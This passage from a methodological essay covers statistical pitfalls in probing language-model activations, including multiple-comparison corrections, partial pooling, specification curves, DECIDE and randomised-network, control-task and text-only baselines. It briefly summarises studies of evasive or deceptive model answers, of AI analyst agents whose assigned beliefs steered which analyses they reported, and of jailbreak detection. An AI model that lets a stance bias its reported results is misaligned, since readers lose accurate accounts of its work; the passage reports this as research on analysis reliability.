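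Both methods assume a fixed probe and fresh, independent questions. If the researcher switches to another layer halfway through because it looks better, the guarantee no longer holds.

### Rothman's objection to correction

The objection to correction is older than interpretability research. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman pointed out in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990) that corrections reduce false positives only by causing more false negatives. In the running example with 100 questions, correcting for 96 tests lowers the power to detect a probe with 60% accuracy from 62% to about 9%.

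Rothman also rejected the premise behind routine correction, that chance is the first explanation for everything in a dataset. He called this the universal null hypothesis and thought it undermined empirical research, which assumes that nature follows regular laws. He argued that because scientists study nature and not random numbers, they will make fewer errors of interpretation if they don't adjust for multiple comparisons. He also thought they should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong, because otherwise they will miss important findings.

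How well this applies to probing depends on the property. Researchers have already decoded answer correctness from several models, so it would be odd to assume that none of the 96 combinations carries information about it. That assumption is more reasonable for a property nobody has decoded before.

It also matters that the researcher publishes all 96 scores, because a reader who sees only layer 20's score cannot judge whether that layer stands out from its neighbours. Rothman's argument does not justify taking that score at face value when it is reported alone.

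### Partial pooling

In *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) recommend using a multilevel model to guard against estimates that are extreme by chance. The model treats related estimates as draws from a common distribution and pulls each one towards the group average, with noisier estimates moving further. This is called partial pooling, or shrinkage. A classical correction instead leaves each estimate unchanged and widens its interval.

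Let y_j be the measured accuracy at layer j, σ_j its standard error, μ the average accuracy across layers and τ the standard deviation of the true accuracies. The pooled estimate is

θ̂_j = (y_j/σ_j² + μ/τ²) / (1/σ_j² + 1/τ²)

This is a weighted average of the layer's own score and the group average, with weight τ²/(τ² + σ_j²) on the layer's own score.

Suppose that layer 20 scores 66% on 100 questions, while the 32 layers average 54%. The standard error is about 5 points. If the 32 scores have a standard deviation of 5.8 points, their variance is about 34. Sampling noise accounts for 25 of that, which leaves τ² = 9, or τ = 3 points. The weight on layer 20's own score is then 9/34 ≈ 0.26, and

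θ̂₂₀ = 54 + 0.26 × (66 − 54) ≈ 57%

with a 95% interval from about 52% to 62%. The simplest correction for 32 layers would keep the estimate at 66% and stretch the interval from about 50% to 82%. Here the multilevel estimate is the more useful of the two, because it suggests that layer 20 is probably a little above chance and that most of its lead over the other layers is luck. With 1,000 questions, the weight would rise to 0.78 and the estimate to about 63%.

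The calculation assumes that the errors at different layers are independent, which is doubtful when every layer is tested on the same questions. An unusually easy test set raises all the scores together, so it adds nothing to the differences between layers. Subtracting the full 25 then removes too much, which shrinks the estimates too far. The model also treats the layers as interchangeable, although a middle layer usually resembles its neighbours more than it resembles the first layer. A better model would pull each score towards a smooth curve over depth.

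### Two papers that decline to correct

In *Curved Inference II*, Manson (2025) tests whether "semantic surface area", a measure of how far and how sharply a model's activations move through the network, differs between transparent and evasive answers. Two models, five prompts and two ways of labelling the answers make 20 primary tests. Manson does not correct for them because he considers the work exploratory and fears that strict corrections would hide real patterns. He relies instead on effect sizes, replication across both models and agreement with his theory. He treats a Cohen's d (the difference between two group averages divided by their standard deviation) above 0.8 as meaningful whatever the p-value.

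A correction would have changed few of the results. Of the 18 p-values reported on the full data, 14 are below 0.05. Dividing that threshold by 20 would leave 11, including all ten from the larger model, LLaMA3.2-3b.

The result Manson emphasises most is much weaker. For one prompt given to Gemma3-1b, the p-value fell from 0.555 to 0.048 when he kept only the answers that three language-model judges labelled unanimously. The effect size was 1.24, large by his standard, but it comes from comparing 60 answers with 3. His replication criterion also gives mixed results. For the prompt he calls malicious, the difference in Gemma3-1b is small and in the opposite direction to that in LLaMA3.2-3b. For the deceptive prompt, all 61 unanimously labelled answers from Gemma3-1b had the same label, so no difference could be measured.

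*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) studies behaviour rather than activations. Three language models repeatedly use a software tool that occasionally fails, and Mao tests whether their explanations and stated confidence change as failures become rarer. Mao reports 18 significance tests at the 5% level without correcting for multiple comparisons, and asks readers to treat every p-value as exploratory. Mao doubts that a mechanical correction would be more honest than reporting each result with its effect size, standard error and a statement of what the result does not establish.

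One of Mao's results supports Bogdan's advice to collect more data. With 120 trials, the models appeared to write 5.15 fewer words when told directly about a failure (p = 0.0095). After 90 more trials, the difference shrank to 3.71 words and the p-value rose to 0.109, so Mao withdrew the claim. A correction for 18 tests would also have rejected the original result, since it requires a p-value below about 0.003, but the extra trials gave a better estimate of the effect. Mao had added them because two other tests were borderline, and acknowledges that this made the choice of tests depend on the data.

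### Where cheap data runs out

A researcher can easily generate more text, but the claim may need a different kind of data. Ten more paraphrases of each question do not add base questions, and a competition may set only 30 problems a year. Manson sampled 100 answers for each prompt and model but used only one prompt per strategy, so more samples would not show whether another wording gives the same result. A claim about how networks of a certain kind develop requires several separately trained networks, which can be very expensive to train.

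Bogdan himself warns that tokens from the same response are so alike that treating them as separate observations can ruin an analysis. In one of his projects, the measurements were so resource-intensive that they covered only 20 responses. He and his coauthors calculated one correlation per response and reported that 18 of the 20 were positive. If positive and negative correlations were equally likely, at least 18 positives would occur about twice in 10,000 tries, so even 20 responses can be enough when the effect is consistent.

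When data really are easy to collect, a small p-value stops being informative. With 100,000 independent questions, a score of 50.5% has a p-value of about 0.0008, but a probe with that score would be useless for nearly any purpose. Bogdan accepts that almost everything correlates with everything else in a large enough sample. A researcher still has to decide what size of effect matters, such as the 60% in the running example, and that decision is a large part of a power calculation.

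Effect sizes are also harder to compare than a fixed standard such as d > 0.8 implies, because they depend on whether the data were averaged first. In Bogdan's hypothetical study of school lunches and exam results, the same underlying effect gives a correlation of 0.05 across individual pupils and 0.20 across school averages. Likewise, averaging activations over a whole response may raise a probe's score, so moderate accuracy from a single token can be more impressive than higher accuracy from the average.

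Putting effect sizes first does not solve the problem of selection either, because the largest of many estimates tends to be too large. If the researcher picks layer 20 for its score on the first 100 questions and then pools those with 400 new ones, some of the original luck remains in the average. It is better to fix the layer, the extraction method and the trained probe, and report the score on the 400 new questions alone.

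## The case for running every defensible analysis

More test questions narrow the confidence interval around a probe's score, but the interval still describes a single specification. It accounts for chance in which questions the researcher sampled, but not for how the score would change if they had chosen a different token or a stronger penalty on the probe's weights.

Suppose a researcher trains four logistic regression probes at one layer and tests them on the same 1,000 questions. Each probe uses either the last token or the mean over all tokens, with either weak or strong regularisation. The table sorts these four specifications by accuracy and marks the choices made in each.

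| Accuracy | 60% | 61% | 68% | 69% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | ● | | ● | |
| Mean over tokens | | ● | | ● |
| Weak regularisation | ● | | | ● |
| Strong regularisation | | ● | ● | |

For the 60% probe, the 95% interval runs from 57% to 63%. Two of the other three scores lie outside it, although the researcher could have defended any of the four specifications. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, split the variance of a result accordingly:

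Var(score) = E_M[Var_D(score | M)] + Var_M(E_D[score | M])

Here D is the sample of questions and M is the specification. The first term is the average sampling variance within a specification, which is the only kind of variance an ordinary confidence interval measures. The second term is the variance between specifications. If the four accuracies are the true ones, the first term is about 2.3 squared percentage points and the second is 16.25, so the choice of specification contributes about seven times as much variance as the choice of questions.

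Published findings can be just as sensitive to the choice of analysis. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) cites a project by Aczel and colleagues in which independent analysts reanalyzed the data behind 100 social science findings. Only 34% of the reanalyses closely matched the original result, and 26% found no effect or the opposite effect.

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues, 2016) proposes running the analysis on every dataset that reasonable processing choices could produce, and reporting all the results. The paper applies this method to a study that linked women's political preferences to their menstrual cycle and relationship status. The effect depended heavily on the processing choices, especially on who counted as single, as Bell, Kampman and colleagues (2022) recount in *Modeling the Machine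 Learning Multiverse*. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020) developed a similar method in *Specification curve analysis*, with a standard graph and a test of all the results together.

### From a list of choices to a curve

*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure of listing the analysis decisions, finding legitimate alternatives for each, discarding combinations that make no sense, and running the rest.

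Choosing which alternatives to include takes the most judgement. Options belong in the same grid only if they measure the same estimand, the quantity the study sets out to estimate. In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) recommend including options that are equivalent, or whose relative merits are unknown, and leaving out options that are clearly worse or that measure something else. In the running example, the choice of layers depends on the claim. If the claim is that layer 20 carries information about correctness, layer 5 should be left out because a score there measures something else. If the claim is that the information is available somewhere in the network, all 32 layers belong in the grid.

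Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, show how much a change of estimand can matter. They predicted who has public health insurance and measured whether the predictions were equally good across racial groups. Their evaluation options combine into 28 ways of scoring the same model, and the fairness scores varied widely. But some of those options restrict the evaluation to one city or leave out non-citizens. These options change the population, so the spread across them does not measure uncertainty about one quantity. Simson and colleagues included them to show how someone could make a discriminatory model look fair.

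After running the grid, the researcher plots the estimates in ascending order and marks the choices behind each one underneath. This plot is called a specification curve, and the table above is a small version of it. In a larger one, a reader looks for options whose marks cluster at one end. None do in the table, since every option has one low score and one high score.

A specification curve can also increase confidence in a result. Linde and colleagues reran a study of how much news outlets write about China, using 144 combinations of choices for six analysis decisions. The estimated effect of trade with China was positive in all 144, and most of the 95% intervals excluded zero.

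A permutation test works for the whole curve much as it does for a single probe. The researcher reruns the entire grid on each set of shuffled labels and compares a summary of the real curve, such as its median accuracy, with the same summary of the curves from shuffled labels.

Simonsohn and colleagues summarize the results with the median estimate, the share of specifications that are significant in the predicted direction, and an average of the test statistics. Within each run, every specification must get the same shuffled labels, which preserves the similarity between specifications. With the 480 probes of the running example, 999 shuffles require almost 480,000 fits, or about five and a half days at one second each. With 199 shuffles, the fits take about 27 hours, but the smallest possible p-value is 0.005.

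### Changing one choice at a time

A common robustness check changes one choice at a time from a baseline. It needs fewer runs than testing every combination, but it can miss interactions between choices. For example, a baseline that uses the last token and weak regularisation gives 60%. Switching only to strong regularisation gives 68%, and switching only to the mean over tokens gives 69%. Making both changes gives 61%, although adding the separate gains would predict about 77%.

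Strong regularisation adds 8 points when the probe reads the last token and subtracts 8 when it reads the mean. Statisticians call this an interaction. Detecting it requires a factorial design, which runs all four combinations, because changing one choice at a time leaves one combination untested.

The interaction still has to be distinguished from sampling noise. It is the difference between the two effects of regularisation, 8 − (−8) = 16 points. If the errors of the four scores are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points with 1,000 questions and 9.5 with 100. Even an interaction this large would not be statistically significant on the smaller test set.

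To see what each choice contributes, let a be −1 for the last token and +1 for the mean, and let b be −1 for weak regularisation and +1 for strong. Then

accuracy = 64.5 + 0.5a + 0b − 4ab

reproduces all four scores. The terms are uncorrelated across the grid, so their variances add up: 0.5² + 0² + 4² = 16.25. The interaction makes up 98% of that. Averaged over the other choice, the mean beats the last token by 1 point, and regularisation makes no difference at all.

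The same split works for any full grid in which every combination has equal weight. With d decisions,

V = Σ V_i + Σ V_ij + … + V_12…d

where V_i is the variance due to decision i alone, its main effect, and V_ij is the variance due to the interaction of decisions i and j. Dividing V_i by V gives the first-order Sobol' index, a standard measure from engineering. The total-effect index adds every interaction in which decision i takes part.

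### Measuring decision importance with DECIDE

Rewolinski and colleagues calculate these quantities directly from the grid, in a framework they call DECIDE. For each decision, they group the specifications that match on everything else:

total effect = mean over groups of (variance across the decision's options)

main effect = variance across the options of (mean over groups)

For the choice of token, the weak-regularisation group contains 60% and 69%, with a variance of 20.25, and the strong-regularisation group contains 68% and 61%, with a variance of 12.25. The total effect is the average of these variances, 16.25. The averages for the two tokens are 64% and 65%, so the main effect is 0.25, or 1.5% of the total effect. Dividing the main and total effects by the overall variance gives the Sobol' indices. The total effects of the two choices add up to more than the overall variance because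 both include the interaction.

Researchers more often fit a regression to the grid and read the importance of each decision from its coefficients. Rewolinski and colleagues built a toy grid to show how this can fail. Switching either of two decisions always changes accuracy by 5 points, but whether it rises or falls depends on the other decision. Switching a third decision always changes accuracy by 4 points. A regression without interaction terms gives the first two decisions no importance. A real example comes from the 1,728 specifications that Simonsohn and colleagues ran to examine the disputed claim that hurricanes with female names are deadlier. The choice of whether to take the logarithm of storm damage has a main effect of 0.001 but a total effect of 1.035, the third largest of seven.

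DECIDE improves on older methods less than these comparisons suggest. For the hurricane data, Rewolinski and colleagues fixed one decision at a time and checked how closely the ranking of the others matched the original, which tests the ranking's stability but not its accuracy. The average rank correlation with the original was 0.86 for DECIDE, 0.85 for an existing method that fits a random forest and includes interactions, and 0.69 for regression.

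More distinctively, the framework lets the user replace the mean and the variance with other statistics. In another artificial grid, with 4,096 combinations, one decision lowers accuracy by 30 points, but only when six others have particular settings. That decision ranks last of the twelve by average variance and first by the largest change it can cause. A researcher worried about a probe that occasionally fails badly would want the second ranking.

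DECIDE treats every score as exact, which can mislead in a probing study. Suppose all four specifications had a true accuracy of 60% and each was tested on a different set of 100 questions. Sampling noise alone would give each choice an expected total effect of about 12, not far below the 16.25 in the example. Using the same questions for all four reduces this noise, and averaging over seeds reduces the noise from probe training.

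### When the full grid costs too much

Eleven two-option choices produce 2,048 specifications, and few researchers can run them all if each one requires new activations or a newly trained network. Simonsohn and colleagues suggest running a random sample. Liu, Althoff and Heer (2023), in *Approximation and Progressive Display of Multiverse Analyses*, compared three sampling methods. The first draws specifications at random, the second goes through the options in turn and draws an unused specification containing each, and the third favours specifications with the most influence on a linear fit. On average, about 20% of the specifications were enough to estimate how much each decision mattered, and in the best case the second and third methods needed half as many runs as the first.

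A random sample of the grid can leave out some members of the groups that DECIDE compares. If a choice has two options and the researcher runs 20% of the grid, the sample includes both members of a pair only about 4% of the time. The researcher can avoid this by sampling settings of the other choices and running every option of the choice of interest for each sampled setting.

Fractional factorial designs use a planned subset instead. Suppose the researcher adds a third choice, whether to standardise the activations, and runs only four of the eight combinations:

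| Token | Regularisation | Standardised | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | Weak | Yes | 60% |
| Last | Strong | No | 68% |
| Mean | Weak | No | 69% |
| Mean | Strong | Yes | 61% |

Although each option appears twice, standardised probes average 60.5% and the others 68.5%, even if standardising does nothing. This design cannot distinguish the interaction between token and regularisation from an effect of standardising. Larger fractions avoid this problem. For eleven two-option choices, a textbook design with 128 runs separates all the main effects and two-way interactions from one another, provided interactions among three or more choices are negligible.

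### Multiverses in machine learning

Bell and colleagues brought the method to machine learning, where many choices, such as the learning rate, are continuous and each specification may require training another network. They trained networks at selected settings and used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between them, to predict results for the rest of the space. They applied this to a dispute over whether the training algorithm Adam is worse than plain gradient descent with momentum. Over 96 settings, the learning rate explained about 99% of the variation in the gap between the two. Each algorithm did better over part of the range, so earlier papers could disagree because they had tuned differently.

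Their other case resembles the four-probe example. Researchers had reported that networks generalise worse when trained on large batches of data. In the grid, the main effects of learning rate and batch size accounted for only 0.03 and 0.02 of the variance, but their total effects accounted for 0.19 and 0.15. Accuracy held up as long as both increased together. The evidence for the interaction is weaker than it appears from those figures, because the total effects have standard deviations of 0.11 and the formal comparison favours an interaction by less than 2 to 1. Bell and colleagues also had to discard 124 of 224 training runs that failed or did not fit their training data well enough.

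Wayland, Coupette and Rieck (2024), in *Mapping the Multiverse of Latent Representations*, studied the activations themselves rather than a score. They trained networks that compress images into short vectors, using many combinations of settings, and summarised the shape of each network's set of vectors by the scales at which clusters, loops and voids appear and disappear. To measure sensitivity to one setting, they grouped networks that shared all the other settings, took the variance of the summary's size within each group, averaged these variances and took the square root. Without the square root, this is DECIDE's total effect. Networks that performed about equally well often produced sets of vectors with considerably different shapes, so similar scores do not imply similar representations. The measure can also miss differences, because it treats two sets of vectors with different shapes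 as the same if their summaries are equally large.

### AI agents as analysts

Human researchers rarely record the analyses they tried and dropped, but AI agents can log every analysis they try. Miao and colleagues gave agents a dataset and a question, such as whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. They told each agent to hold one of two opposing beliefs and to analyse the data rigorously, without asking for any particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 to report. Twenty agents per belief on each of four questions produced 160 reports. A different AI model checked the reports for major errors and passed 137. Human reviewers with statistical training passed 31 of a sample of 40 by majority vote, although individual reviewers often disagreed.

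On immigration, the average estimates of agents with opposite beliefs differed by 0.020, compared with 0.028 among 42 human teams with known views on immigration. A gap of 0.008 appeared even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures to remove any real effect. According to the logs, the two groups of agents got nearly identical results in the first round. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and further when they chose which model to report. For example, two agents got similar negative estimates early on. The one with anti-immigration views took its estimate as evidence, while the other blamed differences between countries and changed the model. The logs thus record data-dependent choices of the kind Gelman and Loken had to imagine.

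Miao and colleagues then pooled the models from all the agents working on immigration, including some with no assigned belief, and kept the 4,392 that passed review. About 71% of the estimates were negative, and the middle 95% of all estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average confidence interval of a single analysis. The sign depended most on whether the agents measured immigration by the number of immigrants living in a country or by the number arriving. The two measures could count as separate estimands, but similar gaps between the camps remained when Miao and colleagues prescribed both the immigration measure and the outcome.

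From this pool they calculate what they call an m-value. For a reported result t₀, it is

m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}

where T is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the pool. A small m-value means that few defensible analyses give a result so extreme. Of 897 analyses by the human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% that random draws would produce. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting. It could also mean that people and agents analyse data differently, since about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried. An unusual analysis may also be the better one. The m-value is best used to decide which results need a closer look, and it is cheap enough for that, as the pool cost about $100 to generate.

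### Objections and replies

A researcher could select the list of options to make a result look robust. Bell and colleagues reply that choosing a range of options is more principled than choosing one, and that others can add to a published list. Linde and colleagues recommend preregistering a small grid of the most important decisions.

Even an honest list of analysis decisions may omit some that affect the results. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) cite an earlier study of many human teams, in which the decisions its organisers had identified explained only 2.6% of the variance in results. In a study of AI analysts, about a third of 1,120 recorded decisions did not fit the prepared categories. Balaji and colleagues therefore extract decisions from the code of finished analyses and group them afterwards. However, some of the unexplained variance may come from combinations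 of known decisions. Rewolinski and colleagues cite a reanalysis of the many-teams data that attributes most of the variation to interactions.

Another worry is that poor specifications dilute good ones. Del Giudice and Gangestad warn that a multiverse can become a "black hole" if its specifications aren't carefully selected. If one extraction method recovers a property with 70% accuracy and nine others read tokens that carry no information about it, the median accuracy is 50%. A failed option can also dominate estimates of how much each choice matters. In Bell and colleagues' grid, the choice of dataset accounted for 83% of the variance, probably because no network learned to generalise on one of the three datasets.

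In most fields, researchers can drop specifications that fit the data badly without looking at the effect of interest. In probing, the probe's accuracy measures both the fit and the effect, so researchers have to decide what to drop before they see the test scores, using only validation data or technical failures, such as a probe whose training did not converge. The median result across specifications may also be the wrong summary. If the claim is that a layer contains some information, one probe that reliably recovers it is enough, and the failure of nine badly designed probes is not evidence against it. The whole curve matters more for claims about how strong the signal is or which layer carries most of it.

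The share of significant specifications is also not a p-value, though readers may take it for a measure of confidence. Suppose the activations carry no information and the researcher tests 96 specifications at the 5% level. If the specifications are nearly identical, all 96 will be significant in about one study in 20, and none in the rest. If they are independent, about five will be significant in a typical study. A share of 100% could therefore correspond to a p-value of only 0.05, and the researcher can tell how surprising it is only by comparing it with the shuffled curves.

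A significant curve does not identify which specifications work. Researchers who want to single one out need post-selection inference, which stays valid even if they choose after seeing all the results. *Post-selection Inference in Multiverse Analysis (PIMA)* (Girardi, Vesely and colleagues, 2024) presents a version for regression that randomly flips the signs of the observations' contributions to the test statistics, using the same flips for every specification, and controls the chance of even one false positive. For probes, researchers can instead shuffle the labels many times, record the highest of the 96 accuracies in each shuffled run, and find the level that only 5% of those maxima exceed. Any specification above that level is significant, whatever the reason for choosing it. With 100 test questions, the level would be 59% if all 96 specifications were identical and 67% if they were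 independent, and the shuffles give the level between these for a real grid. The guarantee covers only specifications in the grid, so adding one later requires a new run.

None of these tests can detect an error that every specification shares. If longer questions are harder for the model, all 96 probes may be picking up question length, and the curve will still be high, smooth and significant. Shuffling the labels does not reveal the problem, because it removes their correlation with length along with any correlation with a representation of correctness.

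## The case for better comparison baselines before more statistics

Suppose the researcher in the running example plans the sample size, corrects for all 96 combinations and still finds a probe with 60% accuracy on 10,000 questions. Luck cannot explain that score. But a classifier that counts the words in each question, without using the model's activations, might score 57% on the same questions, perhaps because the model does badly on certain topics. Most of the 10 points above chance could come from the wording. Adding questions would make the estimate more precise, but neither that nor a stricter correction would show how many of the 10 points come from the activations.

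Some researchers therefore want better comparisons before more statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is the main statement of this view. It asks for error bars and corrections, but argues that they cannot fix a study that makes the wrong comparison.

### A probe on a network that has learned nothing

On 300 film reviews, the paper's BERT with random weights produced scattered correlations, which a correction for multiple comparisons would probably remove. A probe on its activations, averaged over each review, also scored above chance on reviews it had not seen.

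With 30,000 reviews, a probe on a network with random weights would probably still score above chance, and the p-value would be far smaller. Such a network still gives every word its own vector, so the average of a review's word vectors depends on which words the review contains. The probe can learn that some of those words are more common in favourable reviews.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

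- Estimation error: the result changes with the data, the seed or the settings, or it is one of many uncorrected tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the kind considered fits badly, as when a linear probe looks for a property that the network encodes nonlinearly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch between estimand and claim: the study measures one thing and makes a claim about another. For example, it measures whether a probe can decode a concept and concludes that the network computes it.

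Larger samples and statistical corrections reduce only estimation error. The random BERT case involves both estimation error and a mismatch. A suitable null model, which is a system known to lack the effect, exposes much of the mismatch. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems.

### The randomised-network test

To find out whether training added anything, the paper proposes the following test:

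1. Train the probe on the real network's activations and record its score.
2. Give the network new random weights and repeat the whole analysis, including the training of the probe.
3. Do this for B random networks.
4. Count the random networks that score at least as high as the real one, and calculate

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0099. The result is significant at the 5% level if at most four of those networks match the real network.

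The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks. On 1,000 film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was distinguishable from the probes on 100 random networks. Guessing was therefore far too easy a baseline. Training may still have added information about sentiment, since a non-significant result can't rule that out, and the advantage over the random networks grew towards the later layers.

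With 500 sentences, only BERT's middle layers scored significantly above the random networks on parts of speech. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the input word vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

The remaining task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small language model. This time the researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the blocks, the processing stages that follow. The word vectors alone gave an R² (the share of variance the probe explains) of about 0.45. Random blocks lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, and the trained blocks did slightly better. The standardised difference in the final layers was very large, about 25, but even a modest gain in R² can produce a large standardised difference when the random networks score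 nearly alike.

The p-value in this test accounts only for randomness in the networks' weights. Every network processes the same texts, so the researcher still needs a confidence interval that accounts for random variation in the sample of texts.

### What each comparison rules out

Random weights are one of several possible comparisons, and each answers a different question.

| Comparison | What a clearly higher real score rules out | What it leaves open |
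|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Luck in the test set | Any real link between text and label, such as question length |
| Control task | A probe that only memorises words | Whether the information comes from the text or from the network's training |
| All weights random | Architecture and word identity as the whole explanation | Whether the trained word vectors are enough |
| All blocks random, trained word vectors kept | Word vectors as the whole explanation | Which block adds the information |
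| One block reinitialised | The idea that this block makes no difference | Whether the block computes the property, or its loss disrupts later blocks |
| Random rotation of the activations | The idea that any direction does as well as a chosen neuron | Nearly everything about a linear probe |
| Text-only classifier | Surface wording, as far as this classifier can use it | Whether a stronger text classifier would catch up |

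None of these comparisons shows that the network uses the information.

Randomly rotating the activations is of little use for testing an ordinary linear probe. A rotation R turns each activation vector h into Rh without changing lengths or angles. If the original probe has weights w, a probe with weights Rw gives the same output on the rotated activations, because (Rw) · (Rh) = w · h. The usual penalty on large weights is also the same for both probes, because w and Rw have the same length. Logistic regression retrained on the rotated activations therefore gets the same score. Rotation is more useful for testing claims about single neurons, because each coordinate of a rotated vector is a mix of the original neurons.

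Control tasks test how much a probe can memorise. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) assigns each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and keeps that tag wherever the word appears. A probe can predict these tags on the test set only if it has memorised which tag goes with which word, whereas ordinary shuffled labels contain no pattern that carries over to the test set. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

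On first-layer activations from ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's 0.1-point advantage on the real tags may therefore come from a greater capacity to memorise. When Hewitt and Liang shrank its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 points and accuracy on the real tags fell by only 0.1 points. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4).

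Low selectivity is hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that there is no good reason to penalise a probe for memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the study, but another experiment in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions whether performance on random labels comes entirely from the probe. Activations usually reveal which word they belong to, so they contain the information the control task requires.

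*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) still recommends using a control to choose probes rather than relying on accuracy alone.

A control task needs adapting for the running example because no base question appears in both the training set and the test set. If the researcher gave each question a random label, every probe would have an expected accuracy of 50%. The researcher could instead give each topic a random label, since topics occur in both sets.

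### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline is a classifier trained and tested on the same examples as the probe, but with the text as input instead of the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which probes for unsafe prompts, uses logistic regression on word counts, with less weight on words that occur in most prompts. It also tests pairs of adjacent words, sequences of three to five characters, and prompt length alone. The character sequences worked best.

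*Represented but misread* (2026) adds a probe on the average of the word vectors before the network processes them, and a classifier that uses only 14 surface statistics, such as text length and punctuation.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a text classifier and the share of the most common class. The rule is easy to apply, but as stated it does not account for sampling error. It also uses the probe's peak score, which tends to be too high.

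How much a text classifier can explain depends on the property. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a text classifier reached an AUROC of 0.981 at recognising jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Probes transferred to two other models reached 0.932 and 0.669. On sentiment, the text classifier reached 0.834 and the transferred probes reached 0.966 and 0.972, because word counts miss phrases such as "not bad". The jailbreak comparison is somewhat unfair to the probes, since the text classifier trained on labelled examples and the transfer used no labels.

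A probe that beats a simple text-only classifier shows that the network has made the information easier to read, perhaps by computation or with knowledge from its training. It does not show that the activations contain information the text lacks. The network computes its activations from the text, so a sufficiently powerful text classifier could in principle match any probe, if only by simulating the network.

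### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The same score can be impressive on one dataset and unremarkable on another. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score against two reference points. The floor is the best score that a stated set of simple inputs allows, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the share of it that the probe recovers is

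U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tested the idea on small transformers that combine the results of several studies into one estimate. Each study reports an effect and a sampling variance. The true effects also differ between studies by an amount that the network never sees and has to infer. The probe's target is

T = log Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²)

where σᵢ² is the sampling variance of study i and τ² is the hidden variance between studies. The floor uses only the sampling variances, and the ceiling uses the reported effects as well. Because Garg generated the data, he could calculate both exactly.

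After a change to the data made sampling variance dominate, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling on R² fell too, so the drop may not mean that the network represents the target less well on unfamiliar data.

| Data | Floor | Probe | Ceiling | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.63 / 0.81 ≈ 0.78 |
| Changed | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.31 / 0.38 ≈ 0.82 |

The probe recovered about the same share of the headroom in both cases. The small rise in U is well within the variation between training runs (standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.08). Headroom can shrink because the target stops depending on the hidden variable, which raises the floor, or because the data contain less information about that variable, which lowers the ceiling. Here it shrank mostly because the ceiling fell.

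U stayed steady after the change, but the network's prediction error rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times the error of an estimator that knows the hidden variance. Part of that increase could reflect the poorer data, but the network may also have made worse use of what it represented, which U does not measure.

### Four published claims against a text floor

Garg also calculated floors for four well-known probing studies. The true ceilings are mostly unknown, so he set them to 1, which can only lower a positive U.

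Gurnee and Tegmark reported that Llama 2 represents the coordinates of named places. Predicting the coordinates from the spelling of the names alone gives an R² of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. The published probes scored between 0.80 and 0.91, closing 63% to 77% of the gap between the spelling baseline and a perfect score, so this part of the claim holds up well. For places in New York City, the spelling baseline is 0.33 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.37), and the published scores were 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger. Those scores could reflect borough names and numbers in the text rather than a map of the city.

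Li and colleagues probed a network trained on sequences of Othello moves and reported that it represents the board. Garg's baseline, which uses who placed each disc but ignores whether later moves flipped it, reaches an accuracy of 0.80. A linear probe for whether a square is black, white or empty reaches 0.74, which is below the baseline. A nonlinear probe reaches 0.89, which closes 45% of the gap between the baseline and perfect accuracy.

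Nanda and colleagues had found that a linear probe does much better when the labels say whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. With those labels, Garg's linear probe scores 0.99 against a floor of 0.81. The network does seem to track flips, but relative to the player about to move.

A probe can score below the floor even when the activations contain new information, if they have also lost part of the simple information. Garg therefore trained linear probes on the disc placements and the activations together. Adding the activations did not improve the score for the black and white labels, but raised it by 18 points for the labels relative to the player.

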